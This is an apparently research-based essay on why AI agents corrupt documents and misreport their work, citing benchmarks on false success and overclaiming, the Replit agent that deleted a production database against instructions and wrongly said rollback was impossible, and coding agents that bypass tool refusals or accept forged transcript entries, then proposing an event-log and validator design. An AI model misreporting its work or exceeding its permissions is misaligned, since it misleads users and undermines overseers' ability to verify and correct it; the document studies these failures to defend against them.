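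This makes early spot checks unreliable. Only 6.5% of Gemini's runs had a large failure in the first round trip, so someone who checked only the first result would have missed about five in six of the runs that eventually had one. Checking a random later edit is not much better if the reviewer compares the document only with the previous version, because damage from an earlier edit would be in both. A comparison with the original would reveal the damage no matter when it happened.

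Checking a sample of the document's contents has a similar weakness. If 10% of a ledger's entries are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has about a 65% chance of finding an error (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one entry in 200 is wrong, the chance is about 5%, and a changed approval threshold is this kind of isolated error.

Stronger models' errors are also harder to see. Missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss for the weakest models but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, whose documents kept most of their parts but contained wrong content. Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket recommends in IT Brew that teams check the word counts of documents that shouldn't change. That check would catch a missing page but would miss a change from $200 to $250, which leaves the word count the same.

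### Why the tools didn't help

Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a basic harness with tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python. The models could then edit a file without retyping it, but their final scores were about 6 points lower on average than without tools. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

The harness had no tool for applying patches, so this result isn't evidence against them. A model could write a search-and-replace script in Python, but GPT 5.4 used only code in 45% of tasks and wrote out files itself in 49%, while GPT 4.1 used only code in 10%. The models therefore often still regenerated documents, and they also had to process two to five times as much input. The researchers had also chosen tasks that a short program couldn't complete. Splitting a ledger by category, for example, requires the model to decide where each entry belongs.

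### What the results mean for real products

After the paper attracted attention, Microsoft published a clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The note describes the benchmark as a stress test of long workflows with little human checking, not a measure of task success or user outcomes. The simple harness used in the test does not represent production systems, which the note says can reduce the damage through verification, specialised tools and human oversight. The researchers stand by the main result, a loss of roughly 19–34% for strong models and under 1% for Python.

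These are fair limits on what the study shows, but the clarification includes no measurements from production systems, so how much such safeguards reduce the loss is still unknown. The benchmark also describes one common situation well, in which someone asks for a change, accepts the new file and later asks for another change to it.

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for newer models or better harnesses. Newer models would probably do better, given that 16 months separate GPT 4o at 14.7% from GPT 5.4 at 71.5%. Later benchmarks use different tasks, so they can't supply the missing figure, but they do suggest that preserving a document remains difficult:

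- *DocOps* (2026) tested agents on 210 tasks with files in their native formats. Performance fell substantially when tasks became longer or required the agent to preserve the document's structure.
- *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on edits in Microsoft Word, and even the best one scored lower when a task combined several edits.
- *WordInferBench* (2026) found that agents sometimes changed other parts of a Word document even when the edit had a specific target.

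*WordInferBench* also asked nine people to make the same edits by hand. Their accuracy on individual formatting attributes was similar to or only slightly better than the best agent's. DELEGATE-52 has no human baseline, so its results don't show that a person retyping the same ledger would do any better, though people rarely retype a ledger to change one entry.

### Limiting what the model can change

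A designer can combine several safeguards, each of which deals with different errors.

| Safeguard | What it prevents or catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protected original | Loss of the only good copy | Every error, until somebody compares the copies |
| Small patch | Accidental changes outside the patch | Wrong text in the patch, a patch in the wrong place, related passages that also needed changing |
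| Comparison of untouched regions | Any change outside the permitted region | Errors inside that region |
| Parser | Broken formats and missing fields, plus altered values if it has the original for comparison | A new value that is valid but wrong, and anything the parser ignores |
| Version history | Permanent loss of earlier versions | Any error that nobody has noticed |

The protected original must be somewhere the agent can't write. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how Claude deleted the current syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude of the University of Chicago. The files were later recovered through the storage service Dropbox. Claude might also have deleted a copy kept in the same folder.

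A patch leaves the model less text to get right. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a patch format that gives the file path, a line number, the lines to delete and any lines to add. The harness leaves all other lines unchanged. To shorten the return period, the model would output only the old line and the new one, and that patch could not change the approval threshold elsewhere in the file.

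There is some evidence that patches also produce better edits. In *Solvita* (2026), a paper on competitive programming, GPT-5.4 had up to eight attempts per problem and solved 82.4% of the problems on one benchmark when it repaired its program with patches, compared with 75.8% when it rewrote the program each time. These figures measure whether the final program worked, not whether the correct parts survived. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) comes closer to measuring that, using models that can fill gaps in existing text. Widening the gap forced the models to regenerate correct code, and the result could work poorly even though the gap covered everything that needed changing.

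A patch can still change the wrong text if it locates the edit by searching for nearby text. *Causal Edit Serialization* (2026) points out that this search is ambiguous when the same text appears more than once. If the refund policy also says that customers receive their money within 30 days, a patch that searches for "30 days" could change the wrong promise. The harness can prevent this by rejecting any patch unless its search text matches exactly one place.

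A patch may also be too small. If the policy repeats the return period in a list of common questions, changing only one mention makes the document contradict itself. *LEDGER* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty of document editing and tests whether agents keep cross-references and dependent sections consistent. *PAFT* (2026), a paper on program repair, describes the opposite problem, which it calls over-editing. In its example, the bug needed a very local change, but the model also rewrote a condition and moved statements, and the program failed its tests.

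### Checking what should have stayed the same

Before the harness commits an edit (enters it in the authoritative record), it can compare the new file with the old one everywhere outside the permitted region. For a text file, this comparison is exact and needs no model. It would catch an altered threshold in a regenerated policy even if the rest of the document read perfectly. Saving a Word file can change hidden data that no reader would notice, so an exact comparison may raise false alarms. A parser can ignore those differences and compare the text, tables and formatting.

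Some edits affect every part of a document. Splitting a ledger by category moves every entry, so the harness has to check something the move should not change, such as how many times each combination of date, payee and amount occurs. That would catch deleted entries, duplicates and altered amounts, but not an entry in the wrong category. Until the check passes, the harness should save the new files separately and keep the original ledger as the authoritative record.

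Parsers take work to build, though a company that edits only a few kinds of document needs only a few of them. Laban and colleagues wrote one for each of their 52 domains, using existing software where they could, and repeatedly corrected parsers that rejected good output. They tested each scoring program by deleting parts of a document and confirming that the score fell at least in proportion to the amount deleted. General-purpose measures of text similarity and a model judge were both poor substitutes.

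A weaker structural check is whether the file still opens or compiles. *PatchWrite* (2026), a paper on editing AI-drafted manuscripts, warns against taking a section that compiles as proof that the rest of the paper is unchanged. Its system limits each edit to a specified range of lines and accepts the edit only if the manuscript compiles and passes a check on its evidence. In a test with 192 short editing jobs and one model, 84.9% of the accepted patches passed a strict test of whether they had fixed the fault. The rest failed it despite passing the system's checks, so protecting the surrounding text doesn't ensure that the edit itself is right.

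### What version history adds

Version control systems such as Git keep each saved version of a file and show the differences between versions. Someone who finds an error can use this history to trace it to the edit that introduced it, but version control doesn't detect errors itself.

Saved versions make it easier to undo one bad edit if the model made small patches than if it regenerated the whole document each time. Suppose a shop discovers after fifteen edits to its purchasing policy that the fourth one changed the approval threshold. Restoring the third version would also remove the eleven good edits that came later. If each edit was a small patch, the staff can reverse the fourth and keep the rest, provided that no later edit depends on it. If the model regenerated the policy each time, the fourth version may contain dozens of reworded sentences along with the wrong threshold, and a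 reviewer has to decide which of them to keep. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for editing office documents, proposes testing whether agents can remove one approved change while keeping another, but its experiments do not include that test.

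## How often is an agent wrong about what it has done?

Version history helps only after someone notices an error, and people tend to stop looking once an agent reports that it has finished. The closing note on order 4471 could easily stop them from looking. Once it is posted, the ticketing software closes the case, any step waiting for the refund can start, and no employee has a reason to check the payment provider's ledger. A completion message is therefore a record of the task's state, even if the designers meant it only as a courtesy.

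*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who delegate a task rarely follow each step, so they use the agent's report to decide what to accept. An agent that resumes the work in a new session also depends on what earlier sessions recorded. If the first reader misses a false claim, it may never be checked again, because whoever continues the task reads the report instead of retracing the actions.

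### Comparing a report with the ledger, the transcript and the request

Studies of false reports use different evidence to decide what counts as false:

- A *false success* is a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. The closing note on order 4471 is one, because it gives the refund as $245 and the ledger shows $120.
- An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The note would contain an overclaim if the summariser had added that the agent looked up both payments in the ledger, since the transcript has no such lookup.
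- An *omission* leaves out a gap between the work that the user requested and the work that the agent did. A note that the shop had refunded $120 for the first item would be true, but nobody could tell from it that the second payment had failed.

One sentence can be wrong in more than one way. The claim of a full refund is also an overclaim, because the transcript records the timeout. If the payment service had wrongly confirmed the second payment, the note would have matched the transcript but still been a false success. An agent that pays both refunds correctly but describes a lookup it never made has overclaimed on a successful task. So a low rate of one error doesn't imply a low rate of the others.

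### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures false success in published runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. After each run, a program compares the final state with the one the task required. In one example, an airline agent tells the customer that it has updated the reservation and refunded $686, but the database has no record of either.

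The sample covers 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" marked a false success, while an admission such as "I cannot" or a handover to a human marked an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. The last column below is calculated from the others.

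| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success, share of failures | Honest failure, share of failures | False success, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | under 1% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | about 6% |

The 45% and 47% are shares of failed runs, not of all completion messages. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11–12% of the claims in the airline and retail tasks were false. If some successful runs ended without one, the share was higher.

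Sorting by wording is a rough method, though Advani checked 200 of the labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them. It may count as a false success an agent that made the wrong change but described it accurately, such as one that moved a customer to the wrong flight and confirmed that flight. That message misleads the customer less than one confirming a refund that doesn't exist. The comparison with the database is still essential, because language models that read the transcripts were not much better than chance at spotting false successes.

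False success is rare in the telecom tasks, where both the agent and the simulated customer can observe the state. A customer whose phone still has no connection can tell the agent before it closes the case, which would explain the low rate. But telecom is the only domain in the benchmark with a second observer, it produced just 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the rest in other ways. Advani therefore treats this explanation as a hypothesis to test.

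False success also varied widely by model, making up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the failed runs that Advani inspected, Qwen tended to generate arguments that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Advani also examined older runs from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps for email, payments and music, and found false success in 75.8% of the failures in which the agent's own status report was informative. Those runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so the figure applies to an earlier generation of models. AppWorld agents finish by writing a status of "success" or "fail" to a database, but two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they completed a run, whatever the outcome. In those designs the field recorded only that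 the agent had stopped, and another program could not detect this from the field itself.

### Claiming to have read every file

Overclaims require a different test, because the evidence is in the transcript. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues built OverclaimBench from five file-review tasks (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In one task, the agent plans a software team's next few weeks from the team's backlog, and in another it vets a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it examines code for security problems, faults in the infrastructure settings, or readiness for release. The files fit within every model's context window, and the agent is asked to report how it scoped its review.

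Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. The researchers ran each model 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

Smyth and colleagues count a file as *touched* if the agent's tool results contain at least one line that appears in no other file, so a search that returns one such line is enough. Files read by a sub-agent count too. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

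The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The agent claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. About 55% of all 1,140 runs ended with a misleading report. Even among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Models misled their users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 always said how much it had read, but in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs it falsely claimed to have read everything. Grok 4.6 made that claim in only 8 of 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention that its review was incomplete. A team that checked only for false statements would rate Grok far better than Opus 5, although Grok's users would more often have been misled.

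The researchers planted one to four defects in each task to test whether falsely claiming a complete review affected the result. Agents that made this false claim missed 58.2% of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that touched every file.

Whether an agent reported a defect depended mainly on whether it had read the relevant lines. It reported the defect 83.2% of the time when it had, and 1.8% when it hadn't. The false claim didn't cause the misses, since agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed an even higher share, 76.8%. An honest report is still useful because its reader knows that someone has to check the remaining files.

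These rates apply to long and tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large file collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between makers. They used code to determine which files each agent had touched, but relied on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge whether the report disclosed the gap.

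Training may explain part of the problem. If a grader sees only the final report, it may score a confident claim of completion above an admission of failure, and the model learns to make such claims. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs.

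Smyth and colleagues' second possible explanation is that the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, so training could not have taught them to distinguish doing the work from claiming it. The benchmark doesn't test either explanation. Anthropic reports that its more recent model Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. That result comes from the company's own automated audit, and Smyth and colleagues did not test the model.

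### False claims in real coding sessions

Benchmarks can make a problem look more common than it is in ordinary use, so data from real work is useful. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to log publicly, and compared each report with the agent's earlier messages and tool results. They found at least one *unfaithful* claim in 162 reports (37.2%), meaning a claim about the agent's work that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one such claim.

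This definition is broader than false success because it also covers wrong counts and unsupported explanations in reports on successful tasks. But claims left unresolved because the records were missing don't count toward the 37.2%.

To learn what kinds of mistakes agents make, the researchers analysed 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. A few claims belong to more than one category.

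| Category | Share of claims | Example from the sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent updates one form and announces that all changes are in place, but other controls on the page still work the old way |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent adds four to-do files to the existing six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presents one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
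| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reports a healthy new deployment, but the health check belongs to an older version |

Users had to notice these errors before they could object, so the shares may be different among errors that nobody noticed.

In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared program. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The user discovered this only because the pull request still showed conflicts. The merge, tests and push had all happened, and the passing tests made the report more believable, but the agent had not updated the pull request.

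In the case of the miscounted to-do files, a false report entered a stored record. After the user asked how six items had become 14, the agent listed the directory, found ten, and had to correct the figure in a project status file as well as in the conversation. If the user had not asked, an agent in a later session could have started from the uncorrected file. When users objected to a claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time; the medians were 3 turns and 5.6 minutes.

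The retail tasks in tau2-bench are the closest match to the shop in our example, and they suggest a false success in about one run in ten for models of that generation. The rate of misleading reports is probably higher when agents review large collections of files. There is no good overall average because the rate depends heavily on the length of the task, how often the agent fails, and what counts as a false report.

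### When the confirmation itself is false

An agent can report its transcript accurately and still be wrong, because a tool can confirm a change that never happened. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, tested this with BreakingWeb, a benchmark of 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. Each agent attempts a task once on the normal site and once on an altered version. In one type of alteration, the site sends its usual success response but leaves the stored data unchanged. The agent can detect this by rereading the data.

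Six browser agents failed 70% of 504 runs in which they received forged responses. In a typical run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for an item, received the forged confirmation, and stopped at the fifth step without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

Some of these runs would probably have failed even without the forged responses, because the same agents failed about 44% of the time on the normal websites, across all 519 tasks. Running out of time does not explain all of the failures. Across all the types of alteration in the benchmark, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent itself declared finished had failed, depending on the model.

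In the item-return case, an auditor who compared the agent's report with its transcript would find nothing wrong, because the transcript contains a success response. The auditor would have to check the order database to find the error. People also make such mistakes, but less often. The alterations lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by 10 percentage points on a subset of 140 tasks, and lowered the six agents' pass rate by an average of 22.9 points across the whole benchmark.

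Agents can also fail to recognise that they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulated houses, where the models saw only camera images and received no signal that an action had worked. InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state in 39.9% of episodes, but it both reached that state and gave a correct final report in only 17.4%, often because it carried on until it ran out of steps. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the state about as often (40.4%) and did both in 37.1%. At the shop, an agent that doesn't recognise a completed refund might issue it again.

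### Relaying a sub-agent's claim

When one agent delegates to another, the first reader of a completion message is also a model. Suppose the payment sub-agent on order 4471 tells the planner that it has issued both refunds. The planner's context contains that message but not the two payment calls or the timeout. The planner then tells the customer that the shop has refunded $245.

The claim has gained authority, although nobody has added any evidence. It began as a sub-agent's account of its own work and reached the customer as a statement from the agent in charge of the case. Checking it against the planner's transcript would not reveal the error, because the planner did receive the sub-agent's message. An auditor would need the sub-agent's transcript or the ledger to find it.

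Anthropic has acknowledged this behaviour in Claude Opus 5. Its system card, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, states that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. The wording of such an answer gives a parent agent little sign of that uncertainty.

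Smyth and colleagues tested delegation in another 1,200 runs with three Claude and three GPT models. They required the agent to use sub-agents in half of the runs and prohibited it in the other half. In both families, requiring delegation increased the share of runs in which agents touched every file, though the increase was not clear for GPT-5.6-terra. Splitting up a large collection seems to help agents get through it.

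But requiring delegation did not make the reports on the remaining incomplete reviews any less misleading. Between 83% and 100% of them were misleading, depending on the model. This share was higher than without sub-agents for the Claude models, and close to 100% either way for the GPT models. The total number of misleading reports may still have fallen because fewer reviews were incomplete, and explicit overclaims did become less common overall. The final reports alone can't show whether a parent agent repeated a sub-agent's false claim or made its own.

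A parent agent also has less information than the harness does. The harness can store every tool call a sub-agent makes, so it could supplement the sub-agent's message with a list of the files opened or the payments confirmed. If the sub-agent reported "both refunds issued", the parent would then also see that one refund was confirmed and the other timed out.

### The Replit database

An agent's false statement about what is still possible can do as much harm as one about what it has done. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he claimed that the agent had deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed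 that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that Replit's agent had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He then posted that the rollback had worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how he got the data back, but the agent was wrong in both. Replit's own introductory documentation, which The Stack quotes, listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse.

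Lemkin is the main source for what the agent wrote. He thought that it had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options, but he had at first believed that the data was gone. If he had acted on that belief and rebuilt the database from nothing, the agent's statement would have been the authoritative record of whether his data still existed.

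## How can the authoritative state be kept outside the model?

When the Replit agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his database, the data was still recoverable, because the agent's messages could not affect whether it was. A system can keep the whole state of a task independent of the model's messages too. The model may describe the state and request changes, but only ordinary code can make them, and later steps read the code's record instead of the model's description.

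### Propose, validate, commit

One cycle of such a system has five steps:

1. The harness computes a view of the current state from the stored record and puts it in the prompt. This view is a *projection*, which the harness can discard and compute again at any time.
2. The model proposes a *typed change*, meaning structured data with fixed fields such as the kind of action, the order number and the items concerned.
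3. Fixed code, the *validator*, checks the proposal against the current state.
4. If the proposal passes, a single program commits it to the authoritative record. No other program can write there, so all accepted changes have one agreed order.
5. The harness builds the next prompt from the committed state.

Many agents already do the second step, because they make their tool calls as structured data. But *ESAA-Security* (2026), a paper on agents that audit code, points out that a required format reduces syntax errors without settling how state should change over several steps. A proposal to refund order 4471 can have every field in the right format even if the shop has already paid that refund. The validator can detect this only if it looks up the order itself.

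The fifth step is easy to overlook. A harness could check every payment and still leave the model's sentence "I have refunded the order" in the working context, where the task's next step would treat it as true. Rejected proposals can cause the same problem. *Kairos* (2026) describes a program that can hold back an agent's actions before they take effect. When it refuses one, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had happened.

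### Computing the state from events

The stored record could be a table that the writer updates in place. Several agent designs instead use an *event log*, an append-only sequence of recorded facts from which code computes the current state. This approach, called *event sourcing*, comes from business software. *ESAA* (Santos Filho, 2026) takes it from a 2005 description by the software engineer Martin Fowler. Similarly, a bank records deposits and withdrawals and computes an account's balance from them.

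Let e(n) be the nth event and S(n) the state after it. Then

S(n) = apply(S(n−1), e(n)),

where S(0) is the empty state and *apply* is a piece of ordinary code. Programmers call this kind of calculation a *fold*. If the shop wants to know only how much it has refunded on an order, apply adds the amount of each payment receipt and ignores every other event.

The shop can also compute the state as of any earlier event, for example to see what was in an agent's prompt when the agent made a bad proposal. To correct a mistake, the writer adds a new event and leaves the old one in place.

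All of this depends on `apply` giving the same result every time. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system in which the code that reacts to events may not read the clock, generate random numbers or contact outside services except through the runtime. If it needs the time, it uses the one stored in the event.

Business rules need similar care because they can change. Suppose the shop raises its approval threshold from $200 to $300. If apply used the current threshold, it would treat last month's $245 refund as never having needed approval. The event should therefore store the validator's original decision, or at least the version of the rule it used.

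### Why replay reuses the model's old answers

*Replay* means recomputing the state from the start of the log. An engineer might do this after a crash, to check a projection, or to investigate a complaint.

If replay called the planner again, the model might propose refunding only one of the two items, and the recomputed state would not match what the shop had done. Calling the payment service again would be worse, because it could send the refund a second time. Replay therefore has to read the recorded responses from the log.

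ActiveGraph does this by storing every model response under a hash, a short code computed from the complete request, including the instructions, messages, model name and available tools. When replay reaches the same request, the runtime uses the stored response instead of making a new call. It handles tool responses the same way.

Nakajima offers two kinds of replay. In permissive replay, an engineer can edit a prompt. The edit changes the hash, so the runtime makes a new model call and records the result in a new run. In strict replay, the runtime reruns the code, compares each new event with the old one, and stops at the first difference. Strict replay catches code that broke the rules by reading the clock, but only after the original run has finished.

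The same mechanism makes experiments cheaper. To test a different setting from step 150 of a 200-step run, an engineer can copy the earlier events and their recorded responses and pay only for the model calls from step 150 onward.

ESAA (Event Sourcing for Autonomous Agents) has a simpler check. It recomputes its task list from the log and compares a hash of the result with the stored hash. This detects a disagreement between the list and the log, but not a model's false claim recorded in the log.

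### Order 4471 without failures

Suppose the shop adopts this design, and its code sends one payment request for the whole refund instead of leaving a sub-agent to make two. The latest entry in the log for order 4471 is event 7, which records the customer's email and the intake model's reading of it as a request to return both items. The planner's prompt contains a projection with the two items and their prices, the open request, and the amount refunded so far, which is zero.

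The planner proposes refunding both items. Its proposal contains the order number and the two order lines but no amount, so the planner can't get the amount wrong. The validator looks up the lines and computes $120 + $125 = $245. Because this is above $200, the validator requires a manager's approval.

| Event | What it records | Where the content comes from | Refund status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
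| 7 | The email and a reading of it as a request for both items | The customer and the intake model | Requested |
| 8 | The proposal, the amount of $245 and the need for approval | The planner and the validator | Awaiting approval |
| 9 | Approval of the proposal in event 8 | The manager | Approved |
| 10 | A payment request for $245 | The shop's code | Payment requested, $0 confirmed |
| 11 | A receipt for $245 | The payment provider | $245 refunded |

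The manager sees the validator's figure, not the planner's description of the case. The approval names event 8, so an agent can't use it for another refund. *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a similar link for financial agents. Its system checks an exact action against the current policy, issues a temporary authorisation for that action only, and later links the authorisation to evidence of what happened.

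After event 10, the projection still shows that the shop has refunded nothing, because `apply` changes the amount only when it reaches a receipt. A design that counted the request as a refund would reproduce the false closing note from the original run, even with no model involved. If the request had timed out, the status would have stayed at "payment requested", and the shop would have had to check whether the money had moved before trying again.

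The summariser now writes the closing note from event 11. It can write to the ticket but not to the log. If it mistakenly wrote $254, the next session would still get $245, because the harness computes the refund status from the receipt. But the wrong note could mislead an employee who reads only the ticket. For a message this simple, the shop could avoid the problem by having code insert the amount into a fixed sentence.

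### Rejecting a stale proposal

Suppose the customer had also opened a chat with the shop when the log stood at event 7. The chat agent read the order and saw no refunds. The customer now mentions the $125 item, and the agent proposes refunding it. The proposal names version 7 as the state it relies on, but the order has since reached version 11, so the validator rejects the proposal. The harness sends the agent the current state, and the agent can tell the customer that the shop has already refunded both items.

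Without the version check, this proposal could easily have got through, because a refund of $125 doesn't need a manager's approval. A rule that refunds may not exceed the order total would also have stopped it, since $245 + $125 = $370. But the version check works even when nobody has thought of the relevant rule. For example, if a customer changes their address while an agent is arranging an exchange, a limit on refunds won't stop the parcel from going to the old address.

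Programmers call this method *compare-and-swap*. A write succeeds only if the stored version still matches the one named in the write. The comparison and the write must happen as a single step, or another event could occur between them. A single writer makes this fairly simple, because it finishes processing one proposal before starting the next.

A few details decide whether the check is useful:

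- The harness should attach the version number, because it knows which projection it put in the prompt. A model might copy the number wrongly.
- Each order should have its own version. With one version for the whole shop, every new sale would invalidate every open proposal.
- After a rejection, the model has to see the new state and propose again. If the harness merely attached the new number to the old proposal, the check would have no effect.

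Even with a version for each order, the validator will sometimes reject a harmless proposal, for instance when an employee has added a comment to the order. Retrying takes an extra model call, which is usually acceptable, but a record that changes often might need separate versions for separate facts.

The check also covers approvals withdrawn during a task, a situation that *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tests experimentally. If the manager's withdrawal is logged as an event, a proposal that relies on the old approval names an outdated version. The check would miss a withdrawal made by phone and never logged.

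### Three conditions for the commit gate

The validator and the writer form a gate that every change must pass through. Computer security has had a standard for such gates since the 1970s. The US Air Force had asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's conclusions. The panel worried that a malicious user could write a program that took control of the operating system. It found that existing controls could contain only accidents and errors, because designers had assumed a benign environment.

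Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, make almost the same criticism of AI agents. An operating system assumes that any program it runs may be hostile, while agent software treats the model as cooperative. They checked agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found that 65 were missing, most of them protections, and only 11 had a full equivalent.

The standard is the *reference monitor*, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must meet three conditions: every access goes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in a prompt meet none of them. In thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, they also found weaknesses that illustrate each condition.

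*Every access must go through the gate.* In the experiments, access checks were in individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line. At the shop, an agent that has the payment provider's password can send money without proposing anything. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, prevents such bypasses by requiring every service that can change something to accept only the broker's credentials. The shop could likewise give the payment password only to the code behind the gate.

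*The authoritative record must be tamper-proof.* When they resumed a session, all three coding agents accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user. If an agent could write to the shop's log file, it could forge event 9 to approve its own refund. The agent therefore must not have write access to the log, the validator's code or the rules.

*It must be small enough to verify.* The 1972 panel had little faith in testing security by having teams try to break in, because a team's failure doesn't tell the owner whether the system is secure. The alternative is a gate simple enough for people to examine in full. The refund validator needs only a handful of rules about a few fields, so an engineer could review it in an afternoon. Nobody can examine a language model this way. A model used as a gate also has to read the text it is judging, and the model-based permission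 monitor that Li and colleagues tested received text that the agent controlled.

These experiments tested whether a boundary existed, not how often an attack would succeed. But they show why adding a validator to an existing agent isn't enough to keep the record safe. Anderson warned that security rarely works when it is added later. An agent that already has passwords and command-line access has many ways to bypass a new validator.

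### Four systems built on a log

ESAA and ActiveGraph are research systems, each by a single author. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the OpenHands toolkit for coding agents, which is already in production use. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) introduces Amazon's L3M, a newer system written in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove statements about their code.

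| System | Authoritative record | What adds to it | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESAA | A file of events, from which code computes a task list | A fixed orchestrator | Two software projects with 49 and 86 events, no rejected outputs |
| ActiveGraph | An event log, from which code computes a graph of objects and their relations | The runtime, on behalf of ordinary code or a model | One demonstration with 671 events and 103 model calls |
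| OpenHands | One state object that contains an event log | The state object, one update at a time | System errors down from 78.0 to 30.0 per 1,000 conversations |
| L3M | A log for each agent, stored in the version control system Git | One program per agent, the sequencer | 41.7% of 37 tasks solved, against 59.5% for Claude Code |

These measurements give some idea of whether the design works in practice and how much overhead it adds, but none of them shows how often it prevents a false record.

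#### ESAA

ESAA follows the propose, validate and commit pattern most literally. An agent can submit only a result or a report of a problem. The orchestrator checks the format and whether the agent may change the files concerned. It then applies the changes, adds the events to the log and recomputes the task list. Once a task is done, no agent can reopen it, so fixing a defect found later requires a new task.

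In both of Santos Filho's projects, the orchestrator rejected no proposals. He takes this as a sign that the required format kept the agents within the rules. That may be true, but the projects never tested whether the gate stops a bad proposal. The larger project, a clinical dashboard built by four agents, had finished 31 of its 50 tasks when he analysed it.

For that project he cut the number of event types from 15 to 5. He dropped the separate events for file changes because he reasoned that readers of the log could infer those changes from a task's completion. That inference is wrong when a task is reported as complete but isn't. The completion events carry results such as "Rules documented: true", and the paper doesn't describe how those results were determined. A model's claim could therefore become the official status of a task even though only fixed code writes to the log. Agents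 can also add a free-text summary of up to 2,000 characters to each result.

ESAA has no version check like the one that protects order 4471. Its required fields include a key for recognising repeated submissions, but none of them identifies the state that a proposal relies on. Santos Filho lists conflicts between simultaneous file changes as future work.

#### ActiveGraph

ActiveGraph gives models more freedom. In its demonstration, which investigates three companies for an investor, a model-backed routine can add a claim about a company's revenue directly to the graph. The runtime records the routine, triggering event and model request behind the claim, and links the claim to a source document. A reader can trace the claim, but the link doesn't establish that the document supports it.

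The demonstration produced identical logs on two runs because all model and tool responses came from recordings. This shows that replay works. Nakajima does not claim that the design improves an agent's results, and he leaves open how to order events when several programs write at once.

#### OpenHands

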